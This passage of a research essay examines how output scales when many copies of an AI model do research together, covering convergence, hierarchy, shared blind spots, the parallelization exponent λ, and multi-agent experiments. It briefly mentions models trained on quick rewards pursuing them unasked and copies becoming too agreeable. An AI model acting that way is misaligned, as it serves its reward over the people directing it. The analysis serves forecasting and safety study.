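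Groups can also converge without fear, because their members copy whoever seems to be doing best. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this in *The network structure of exploration and exploitation* (2007). Their agents searched for solutions to a complex problem and adopted a neighbor's solution if it was better than their own. When every agent could see many others, the group improved quickly but soon settled on one solution. Groups with fewer connections improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions, because their members kept trying different solutions for longer.

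*Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, later reported an experiment with people. Groups of 16 searched a hidden landscape for the points with the highest payoff, and each person could see the results of a few neighbors. Networks that spread information fastest did best, even though Mason and Watts had designed a problem that should have favored slower ones. Mao and colleagues, who include Mason and Watts, cite this experiment as evidence that collaborating groups can greatly outperform the same number of people working alone. One possible reason for the conflict with the simulation is that people do not always copy whoever is ahead.

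Copies of a model may behave more like the simulated agents. If they all read one shared log and judge its contents the same way, they are likely to agree on which approach looks best and abandon the others. A laboratory can easily prevent some of this by hiding the log from part of the group. It can also restart a copy without the information that led it to a conclusion, which is impossible with a person. But hiding information makes duplicated work more likely, so the laboratory must choose how much repetition to accept for more variety.

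### Hierarchy

Two teams of ten can work very differently if one has a single leader and the other has eight. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, measured leadership using 89,575 self-reports of what authors contributed to a paper. They counted authors as leaders if they did work such as conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting or writing. Their L ratio, the share of authors who are leaders, is 1 in a completely flat team and 1/*n* in a team of *n* with one leader. They call teams with a low L ratio tall.

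Most papers have no such statements, so the researchers trained a model to infer each author's role from evidence such as career length and earlier publications. They then estimated the ratio for 16.4 million papers published between 1950 and 2015. Flatter teams more often combined topics rarely found together and less often developed existing ideas. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Leaders published more in tall teams, while supporting members published more in flat ones.

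These patterns held when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist and adjusted for team size, grants and career age, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. A routine measurement may need one designer and many assistants, so the project could determine both the team's structure and the result. The estimated ratios are also rough. Their correlation with the ratios in the statements was 0.66, so they capture less than half of the variation. The score for developing work is the disruption index reversed, so the dispute over reference counts affects it too, though it doesn't affect the result about unusual combinations of topics.

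Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, defined leadership more narrowly and reached a different conclusion. They counted only authors who had "conceived and designed the experiments", whom they called thought leaders. Across more than 140,000 papers in PLOS journals, three-quarters of them in clinical medicine or biomedical research, teams with more thought leaders were less disruptive. Citations were highest for teams with an intermediate number of thought leaders. Their controls included the number of references.

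The two results may be compatible. If one person designs a study and everyone helps to write it up, Xu and colleagues would call the team flat, but Zhao and colleagues would count one thought leader. Perhaps teams benefit from involving many people in interpreting and presenting research but not in designing it, which would fit Brooks's argument for having a few designers. Neither study tested this directly.

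A common arrangement of AI agents has one lead that plans the work and others that carry it out. With ten agents, this gives an L ratio of 0.1, about as tall as a team can be. Whether that matters depends on why flat human teams seem more original. If the reason is that their members have different ideas, copies would gain little from a flatter structure, because their ideas are similar. If the reason is that the people closest to the data notice things that a distant leader misses, copies would gain as much as people do. For example, when an agent reads ten thousand lines of experimental output and sends the lead agent a one-paragraph summary, the summary leaves out most of the detail.

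### Careers, credit and funding

Scientists also organize their work around credit. Xu and colleagues suggest that a tall team reduces its leader's risk of going without academic credit, because it produces more papers and is cited sooner. The supporting members lose out, with fewer papers and less recognition. Copies have no use for papers or recognition in their own names, so a laboratory could give any of them the speculative project or the tedious one.

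Institutions also influence team structure. *Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 150,817 papers from PLOS journals and *PNAS* across countries. In 45% of papers from China, fewer than half of the authors had a leading role, compared with 20% of papers from the United States. The gap remained among teams of the same size. Tall teams were more common in countries that were more accepting of unequal power and in those where the main funder of basic science supported more tall teams. These are only associations among 15 countries, but they suggest that human teams are sometimes tall for reasons other than the needs of the work.

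Copies could face the same funding pressure as human teams. In Wu and colleagues' data, small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large teams, and copies would depend on a laboratory for computing time much as those teams depended on grants. Training could strengthen the preference for safe projects, because a model rewarded for quick, measurable gains may keep pursuing them even when not asked to.

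### The case for cheap coordination

Copies' strengths as colleagues come from what they share. Trammell notes that AI researchers can exchange code, experiment logs and other outputs in machine-readable form. He also expects that they won't be tempted to leave a leading laboratory to start a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do, taking knowledge with them and repeating work elsewhere. He concludes that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work at once, though he still expects a limit.

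The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed similar advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014). Digital minds are easy to duplicate, copies can share the same goals, and they might be able to exchange memories instead of describing them. Copies with one goal could save much of the time that people with different ambitions spend bargaining and checking that colleagues keep their promises.

Shared weights may even let copies coordinate without sending messages. Two copies that read the same plan will probably interpret it the same way, so one can often guess how the other will name a function or format a result. But the same similarity can cause duplication. If ten copies each pick the most promising project from the same list, they may all pick the same one. A coordinator can fix this by numbering the copies and assigning them different projects, but it cannot assign a project that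 no copy thought to list.

### The case that copies fail together

Copies with the same weights would also make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that even if every instance of a model were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Einstein resisted parts of the theory that Bohr defended, and a hundred Einsteins would have had nobody to argue against their shared objections.

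Copies that check one another's work may miss the same errors. Suppose a copy misses 10% of the errors in a program. If each reviewer's misses were independent, a second review would leave 1% of the errors and a third would leave 0.1%. But if half of the missed errors are of a kind that the model never notices, at least 5% will remain however many copies review the program. The laboratory might also trust the code too much because a hundred copies had approved it. One reviewer with different blind spots could catch more of the remaining errors than all the additional copies.

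People also share blind spots, especially if they studied the same subject at similar universities, though copies share more of them. Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually be more diverse than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to alter than a human brain. Developers could train some copies further on different material or let them learn from different experience.

Training agents differently would give up some of what makes copies easy to coordinate. The agents may interpret the same plan differently, and they can't take over each other's work as smoothly. A laboratory could keep most agents identical for routine work and use a smaller, more varied group to choose research directions and look for errors. It would then need to know which tasks depend on variety, and imagining a cloned human researcher is a useful way to think about that.

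### Cloning one talented researcher

Suppose a leading laboratory could duplicate Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher who works there. Would it get more from *n* copies of Ava or from hiring *n* more engineers?

The argument for the copies is that talent is scarce. A company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates, while every new Ava is as good as the original. The copies would start with the same ideas and training, but engineers often retrain and develop new interests, and there is no reason the Avas couldn't do the same. They could also work on different problems, so they would not simply repeat one another's attempts. On this view, total research effort grows almost in proportion to the number of copies.

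A skeptic can accept this for two or three copies of Ava and still doubt it for thousands. A large company staffed only by copies of Ava would have her blind spots in every department, and probably nobody would notice them. Science often advances through fierce disagreement between people with different backgrounds. If quality matters more than quantity, five copies proposing research directions will not necessarily produce anything five times as good.

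Each side is right in a different situation. Suppose a laboratory has 100 problems, of which Ava can solve 60 and each new engineer can solve a random 30. Ten Avas would finish the 60 sooner than one, but they would never solve the other 40. Ten engineers could solve about 97 (100 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰)), though they might take much longer. The laboratory should therefore copy Ava while it still has problems she can solve. Once those run out, a new engineer would solve 12 of the remaining 40 on average, while another Ava would solve none.

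The example assumes that Ava never learns to solve new problems, which is unrealistic for a human clone. Two Avas who spent five years in different fields would come to think differently. The assumption is more realistic for a copy of today's models. Reading different papers changes a copy's context but not its weights, so its habits of judgment may hardly change unless developers also train it further. The argument for treating copies like additional researchers therefore depends partly on how well they can learn from separate experience.

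The example also doesn't show how many copies a laboratory can use on problems it already knows how to divide. Running 10,000 planned experiments or porting a large program to another language requires a lot of competent work but little disagreement. The blind spots matter more when the laboratory is deciding which experiments to plan.

The table lists each cause with a judgment on whether it would also affect copies of a single model that share a record of their work. Some causes have two rows because only one part would affect copies.

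| Cause of loss in human groups | Among copies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training newcomers | Weaker | Copies share general skills and need only the project's notes or context |
| Communication | Weaker | Messages are fast and cheap, but the amount to read still grows with the group |
| Waiting for earlier steps | Unchanged | A training run takes as long however many agents need its result |
| Reduced effort | Absent | Copies don't tire or weigh their pay, though training on a shared reward could bring the problem back |
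| Taking turns to state ideas | Absent | Copies can all write at once |
| Overlapping ideas | Worse | Copies draw on the same knowledge and habits |
| Fear of colleagues' judgment | Absent | Copies have no reputation to protect, though training could make them too agreeable |
| Converging too early | Worse | Copies tend to judge a shared record in the same way |
| Missing one another's errors | Worse | A blind spot in the weights affects every reviewer |
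| Hierarchy | Unchanged | A lead agent still plans from incomplete summaries, if that is what holds tall human teams back |
| Careers and credit | Absent | Copies don't compete for jobs or authorship |
| Funding pressure | Unchanged | The laboratory still decides which projects get computing time |

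## How progress responds to the number of researchers in a whole field

If a laboratory splits its AI copies into small groups with separate projects, as in a scientific field, how many copies it can use depends on how often the groups find the same things and how many worthwhile projects it can give them. Economists approach this question for human research by comparing the number of researchers in a field, or in a whole economy, with the pace of progress.

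They usually start from an idea production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use this version:

growth rate of A = αS^λA^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and the constant α sets the overall productivity of research. (α and β have different meanings here than in Holtman and Gunther's formula.) The parallelization exponent, λ, describes how the rate of progress changes when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1 and less than doubles it if λ is below 1, a loss economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β describes "fishing out", the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 1, the same number of researchers achieves half the growth rate once technology has doubled.

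The table shows how much a larger workforce speeds up progress at the moment it arrives.

| λ | Speed-up from 2 times the researchers | From 100 times | From 1,000,000 times | Increase in researchers needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 32 | 32,000 | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 4 | 63 | 2,200 times |

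If the number of researchers grows a hundredfold, a field does a month's work in about a day when λ is 0.75 and in about a week when λ is 0.3. The last three of the four rows show diseconomies of scale, but none of the four resembles Brooks's law, which would require λ to be below zero.

These speed-ups fade if the workforce stops growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy, where technology normally advances by about 1.25% a year. If the number of researchers rose a hundredfold overnight and then stayed constant, technology would at first advance by about 40% a year. Ten years later the rate would be below 4%, because the researchers would have used up the easier ideas. The economy would have made about 78 years of normal progress in that decade, compared with 316 years if the initial 32-fold speed-up had lasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that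 research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to keep progress at ten times its normal rate throughout.

### What λ combines

The exponent λ combines several causes of loss in human groups. Researchers duplicate one another's discoveries, and they spend time keeping up with one another's work. As a field grows, its new recruits are also less able on average, because the ablest people tend to become researchers first. A low λ could reflect any mixture of the three.

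Copies of one model don't get less able as a laboratory adds more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that falling average ability accounts for about half of the apparent stepping on toes. If removing this fall in ability halved the gap between 0.75 and 1, λ for copies would be about 0.875, and a hundredfold increase would speed up progress 56-fold instead of 32-fold. But copies may duplicate one another's work more than people do, because they tend to have the same ideas. A value of λ taken from human research could therefore be too low or too high for copies, and the historical data don't show which.

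A university that hires a scientist usually provides a laboratory and a budget too, so past growth in the number of researchers came with growth in equipment. But an AI company that doubles the number of AI copies it runs on the same chips has less computing power left for experiments. Some forecasts account for that computing power separately, which lowers the exponent that applies to the number of copies alone.

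### When AI research speeds itself up

Once AI can do all of AI research, the number of researchers depends directly on what they discover, which isn't true of ordinary research. A better algorithm that lets the same chips run twice as many copies doubles the workforce. Replacing S with A in the production function makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress is self-accelerating if this rate rises with A, which happens only if λ/β, usually written *r*, is above 1.

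Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the condition with a toy model. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If this acceleration continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop it first.

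The toy model assumes that two systems accomplish exactly twice as much as one, so λ is 1. The table keeps the faster sequence of 2, 3 and 4.5 papers but uses values of λ below 1, which means the systems duplicate some of one another's work.

| λ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 2 months | 1.8 months | 1.6 months | 1.3 |
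| 0.5 | 2 months | 2.1 months | 2.3 months | 0.9 |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in every row. But with λ at 0.5, progress slows down instead of accelerating, because the extra systems no longer add enough to offset the growing difficulty.

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing λ or β, because over a long period of steady growth it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels, progress would become ten times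 faster within about a year and a half of full automation, provided nothing else slowed it.

These estimates come from human researchers, however, and *r* is proportional to λ. If AI copies duplicate one another's work more than people do, their *r* will be lower even if ideas are no harder to find. An *r* of 1.2 falls to 0.9 if λ is 25% lower for copies than for people, and Tadepalli's 1.07 falls below 1 if λ is 7% lower. Differences between human and AI researchers could therefore determine whether progress accelerates.

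Tadepalli also objects to measuring the workforce with a single number. If only S matters, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to replacing one capable model with many weak ones. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates without limit only if AI efficiency grows fast enough and AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only sample from the spread of published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. Greater efficiency increases the population of AI researchers in this model, so this result makes the returns to additional researchers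 more important.

### The values forecasters use

Forecasters who need a figure for λ have mostly borrowed or guessed one.

| Forecast or model | λ | Grounds | Speed-up from 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, growth graph (March 2025) | 1 | Leaves out stepping on toes for simplicity | 100 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) | 0.75 | An assumption in earlier work by Bloom and colleagues | 32 |
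| Davidson and Houlden (August 2025) | 0.6 | No good evidence known to them | 16, or 4 with fixed computing power for experiments |
| Whitfill and Wu (August 2025) | At most 1 | No value needed for their question | Not given |
| Tadepalli (October 2026) | At most 1 | Estimates *r* directly | Not given |

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe 0.75 as conservative and mention evidence from Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, say they know of no good evidence for their value. They assume that half of software progress comes from researchers' thinking and half from computing power for experiments. If that computing power is held constant, the exponent on the number of researchers falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Their simulations use exponents from 0.15 to 0.6, which means that a hundredfold increase in copies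 speeds up progress by a factor of 2 to 16.

Their calculation also shows why making researchers faster speeds up progress more than adding researchers. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster (30^0.3). Having each of them think 30 times faster makes it another 5.5 times faster (30^0.5), because a single fast thinker doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times faster. If the company used the same computing power to run 900 systems at human speed, progress would be only 7.7 times faster. A laboratory should therefore prefer faster copies to more copies, at least until the pace of experiments leaves the faster systems waiting most of the time.

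Davidson and Houlden consider this calculation alongside surveys of AI researchers, which imply that software progress would speed up by 10 to 28 times. They use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easier improvements.

They consider the exponent on parallel labor less important than their other inputs because *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the exponent still affects how quickly it accelerates. If *r* is 1.2, software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled with an exponent of 0.3, but 10 times with an exponent of 0.6. The exponent therefore matters for forecasting how much warning society would get.

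In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask instead whether additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Their model includes λ as a possible "parallelization penalty". If researchers can easily substitute for computing power, the condition for an explosion is again that λ/β exceeds 1. If they can't, progress hits a limit set by the experiments, no matter how many copies the laboratory adds or how well they divide the work.

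To test whether AI companies can substitute computing power for researchers, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became cheaper relative to salaries. When the price of labor rose by 1% relative to computing power, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%, which suggests that the companies could readily substitute one for the other. But the largest models also grew over those years, which made experiments at their scale more expensive. After Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

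The evidence for both results is thin. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The conflict still matters for anyone using a single exponent, because a λ of 0.75 may describe how well researchers can work in parallel when each has enough experiments to run, but greatly overstate how much an extra copy adds when they don't.

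### Why λ is hard to estimate from history

When technology and the number of researchers both grow steadily, the production function implies that technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Many pairs of λ and β therefore fit the historical record equally well. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 for the economy from 1930 to 2015 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.29% a year under the first pair and 1.25% under the second, a difference too small to detect in historical data. But a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would immediately speed up progress 100-fold under the first pair and 32-fold under the second.

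Progress in a field may slow over decades because researchers get in one another's way or because they have already made the easy discoveries. Telling these explanations apart requires the number of researchers to change much faster than the stock of ideas, and in the past it rarely did. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort grew by 4.3% a year. Chan and colleagues note that the US research workforce took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, or only about 7% a year.

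AI companies have recently expanded much faster, but their growth doesn't isolate the effect of adding researchers either, because computing power, salaries and the models' abilities changed at the same time. Some studies of scientists who emigrated in large numbers come closer to a natural experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite two, but only to support the general claim that more researchers produce more research.

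Even a precise historical value of the exponent λ would describe workforces that double over a decade or more. Applying it to a jump from thousands of researchers to millions means assuming that λ stays the same over a range nobody has observed.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell argues in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026), and in the report on parallelization constraints based on it, that λ cannot stay constant as the workforce grows without limit. With any constant λ above zero, a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do this with today's tools, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

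Trying everything at once wouldn't help. A model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and Trammell points out that even storing them all would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and they need earlier results to choose well.

Trammell therefore adds parallelization technology to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents, and another would be a simulator good enough for the robot factory to test many changes at once. Effective research input is set by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together.

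A hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 researchers and tools that would let up to 50,000 work together usefully. Below that ceiling, λ is 0.75. If λ stayed constant at any size, expanding to 100,000 researchers would speed up progress 32-fold, and expanding to a million would speed it up 178-fold. With the ceiling, the speed-up is 19-fold in both cases. To go any faster, the laboratory would have to improve its tools or make each researcher faster or more capable.

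A sharp ceiling is a simplification, since in practice the first researcher above it would hardly be less useful than the last one below it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a smoother alternative, credited to Trammell, which assumes that researchers take on the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel first, so each further increase helps less. The growth rate then rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. They choose the units so that a small increase has the same effect today as it would with a λ of 0.75.

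| Increase in researchers | Speed-up with constant λ of 0.75 | Speed-up on the logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 times | 32 | 4.5 |
| 10,000,000 times | 178,000 | 13 |

The curves are hard to tell apart for the changes that economists have observed, but they differ more than ten-thousandfold in the last row. That row matters because in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative forecast, research effort grows ten-million-fold in a decade, which they translate into more than 300 years of technological progress. They acknowledge that even a century of progress is no longer a clear prediction on the logarithmic curve, especially since that curve leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

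If there is a ceiling, its long-run effect depends on how fast it rises. Trammell distinguishes three possibilities for the period after AI takes over research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input, the ceiling never binds and the usual forecasts stand. If parallelization technology improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

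The simple production function can illustrate all three. Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5. Then *r* is 1.5, and the usual forecast is an explosion. Each time software doubles, so does the number of copies.

| Rise in the number who can usefully work at once, per doubling of software | Change in the growth rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | +19% | Progress accelerates as in the usual forecasts |
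| 1.7 times | +5% | Progress accelerates more slowly |
| 1.59 times | None | Steady exponential growth |

If the ceiling rose by less than 1.59 times, growth would slow, even with an *r* of 1.5. An *r* above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in this model but not sufficient. Trammell thinks that the shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. If human research never reached the ceiling, past data can't show where the ceiling was.

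The argument is strongest for very large numbers of researchers and has little bearing on the first few doublings. Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to raise the ceiling substantially at the start. The ceiling might be ten thousand copies for one research problem and ten million for another. Trammell does not claim that it will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion.

### Large scientific fields

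*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) provides some evidence from human science of what happens when a field becomes crowded. Chu and Evans examined 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, along with the 1.8 billion citations among them. They measured a field's size by its number of papers per year, and compared fields of different sizes as well as the same fields as they grew. James Evans also worked on the study of small and large teams.

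In larger fields, the most-cited papers received a larger share of citations. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, while the less-cited half's share fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%. In the largest fields, the top papers received roughly the same number of citations each year, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer each year.

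The list of leading papers also changed more slowly in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their ranking in the next, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. The correlation rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in those with 100,000. Part of this rise may be statistical. In a small field, a few extra citations may move a paper up many places, whereas chance matters less when the leading papers receive hundreds or thousands of citations.

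In larger fields, new papers were less likely to become highly cited, but those that did rose faster. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1%, the median time to get there was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans infer that papers in large fields either attract wide attention at once or never do, rather than spreading gradually from reader to reader.

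They propose two reasons. First, readers who face too many papers judge new work by its relation to famous work, which gives authors an incentive to present their ideas as extensions of familiar ones. Second, new ideas compete for attention. If many appear at once, none may hold enough people's attention long enough to spread through the field.

The share of disruptive papers fell steeply with field size. The last column of the table shows the reported shares multiplied by the number of papers.

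| Papers published per year | Share with a disruption score above zero | Share in the most disruptive 5% of papers | Highly disruptive papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers has a much lower proportion of highly disruptive ones but still produces about seven times as many of them. If such papers were a good measure of progress, λ would be about 0.4. The first tenfold increase in papers multiplies the number of highly disruptive ones by about 4, and the second by only 1.7. Trammell's argument would lead us to expect this kind of slowdown.

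But as in the dispute over team size, these scores will be lower if papers in large fields simply list more references or cite more popular ones. The study also measures a field's size by counting papers instead of scientists, so a field can appear to grow because the same people publish more often. And a field can advance while its most-cited papers stay the same. Chu and Evans note that one article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, though the field has plainly advanced. The article describes a method for measuring the quantity of a protein, which biologists can keep citing whatever they discover.

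A field's age may explain some of the pattern. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans describe the possibility that a young field tries different directions, settles on a productive one, and then grows because of that success. They found that field size had an effect even after accounting for time, and that experienced scientists cited the famous papers more often when their field was publishing more. The second finding makes it less likely that a new generation with different habits is responsible, but they say they can't rule out other causes.

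### Whether attention would limit AI readers

Limited attention would constrain AI researchers less than people. If a paper takes 10,000 tokens to read, a field's yearly output of 100,000 papers takes a billion tokens. At the 500,000 tokens that Chan and colleagues allow for a day of research, 2,000 agents could read all of it in a day. If every agent in a collective writes one paper a day, reading each paper carefully once takes 2% of the collective's time, whatever its size. Agents also have no career reasons to cite famous work.

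A laboratory could therefore have an agent judge every new idea on its merits, which no large human field can do. But it could not have every agent read every paper, and if copies of one model choose which results to pass on to the others, they may all overlook the same unfamiliar ideas.

New ideas would also still compete with one another. Agents can read a proposal quickly, but finding out whether it works may take a large experiment. If they propose a thousand promising training methods and the laboratory can test only ten at full scale, it may choose the ten that most resemble earlier successes. Computing power for experiments would then be scarce, rather than readers' attention, but the effect on unfamiliar ideas could be similar.

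### Measuring λ with agents

AI makes it possible to measure λ in a way that would be impractical with people. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period and measuring how much progress each population makes. Trammell suggests the problem of making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Every population would start from the same code, so the larger ones would not face harder problems just because they came later. This would let researchers separate stepping on toes from fishing out, which they can't do with the historical record.

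The results could show at what group size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination software would show how far that point moves, and so how quickly parallelization technology can improve. The paper also suggests checking which past improvements to NanoGPT training depended on earlier ones. Researchers could in principle have found the independent improvements at the same time, but not those that built on one another.

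The design doesn't specify how computing power should scale with the number of agents. If every population gets the same total, agents in the larger ones can each run fewer experiments, and the result will combine the effects of poor coordination and too few experiments. If each agent gets its own computing power, the result will show how well agents work in parallel, but it will be too optimistic for a company with a fixed supply of chips. Running the experiment both ways would separate the two effects.

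## Experiments that vary the number of AI agents

In records of human teams, larger teams can differ from smaller ones in their work and members as well as their size. Experiments with AI agents can avoid this by giving the same problem to groups of 1, 10 and 100 copies of the same agent. Researchers still have to decide whether total computing power grows with the group or stays fixed, and published experiments differ on this.

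### A hundred agents on one problem

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the experiment that Trammell proposed, but it lets total compute grow with the number of agents. Up to a hundred copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, worked on the same problem for 12 hours, and the best solution that any of them found counted as the result. The 12 problems included machine-learning tasks, writing faster programs for AI chips, formalizing a mathematical proof and exploiting a flaw in a browser. A program scored every solution, so choosing the best one required no judgment.

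On every problem, the researchers compared about a hundred agents working alone with ten teams of ten. On four problems, they also ran single teams of 16 to 100 agents. Team members had no manager or assigned roles, but they shared a forum where anyone could post results.

The single large team did worst for its size. Its score fell on all four problems when it grew from 64 agents to 100, and ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. On two of those problems, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 agents working alone. Teams of ten also beat the solitary agents on 10 of the 12 problems, with scores 27% higher on average.

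Several small teams have an advantage because they combine two effects, which the researchers illustrate with the task of classifying the nodes of a network. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10 about 1.5.

| Use of 100 agents | Attempts | Average score | Standard deviation | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
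| Working alone | 100 | 52.1 | 11.8 | 82 |
| Teams of ten | 10 | 79.0 | 8.5 | 92 |

Working together raises the average score by more than is lost by making fewer attempts. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it would need an average score of 92 to do as well. The best of ten agents working alone scored 69.1 on average, about ten points less than a team of ten, so the forum itself raised scores.

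These results don't show that ten is the right size for a team, because two teams of fifty did best on the classification task, both with the maximum score. The evidence on large teams is also limited to between one and five runs at each size. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest posts and those an agent had not yet read, so some of the drop could come from a poor forum, which a laboratory could improve.

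On the same task, doubling an agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score by less than one point, while pairing it with a second agent for 6 hours raised the score by 5.4. Davidson and Houlden's case for faster researchers over more numerous ones is weaker if an agent runs out of useful ideas halfway through a 12-hour session. However, Wang and colleagues varied session length on only one task, and a stronger model might use the extra hours better.

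### Smaller groups doing AI research

Other experiments have used far fewer agents, with mixed results. *AIRA_2* (2026) ran 1, 2, 4 or 8 research agents, built on Gemini 3.0, for up to 72 hours and fitted a curve in which each additional agent helps less than the one before. The researchers chose a formula in which performance always rises with the number of agents, so the curve could not have shown a decline.

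*AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents that organize their own experiments, did find a decline in performance in larger groups. The largest group was never the best, and on one task the two smallest groups beat the usual nine agents. The paper recommends using only enough agents to occupy the computing power available for experiments.

That advice fits the results of two other studies. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tested ways of training its own robot. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a method that worked, but each extra agent came with extra equipment. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tried four parallel agents on four tasks. They raised the best score by 21% over a single agent on a programming-contest problem but brought no gain on nanochat-autoresearch, the task most like Trammell's suggestion of improving the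 training of a small language model. Four agents are too few to estimate λ, but the result suggests that gains on other optimization problems may not carry over to AI research.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The most widely tested question is whether several agents do better than one agent given the same total compute. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. They kept the instructions and tools the same and matched total reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per attempt.

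In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In centralized teams, an agent called the orchestrator assigned work to the others and checked it. Decentralized teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. The table gives the best and worst of the four team types for each set of tasks, averaged over the models.

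| Tasks | Success of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
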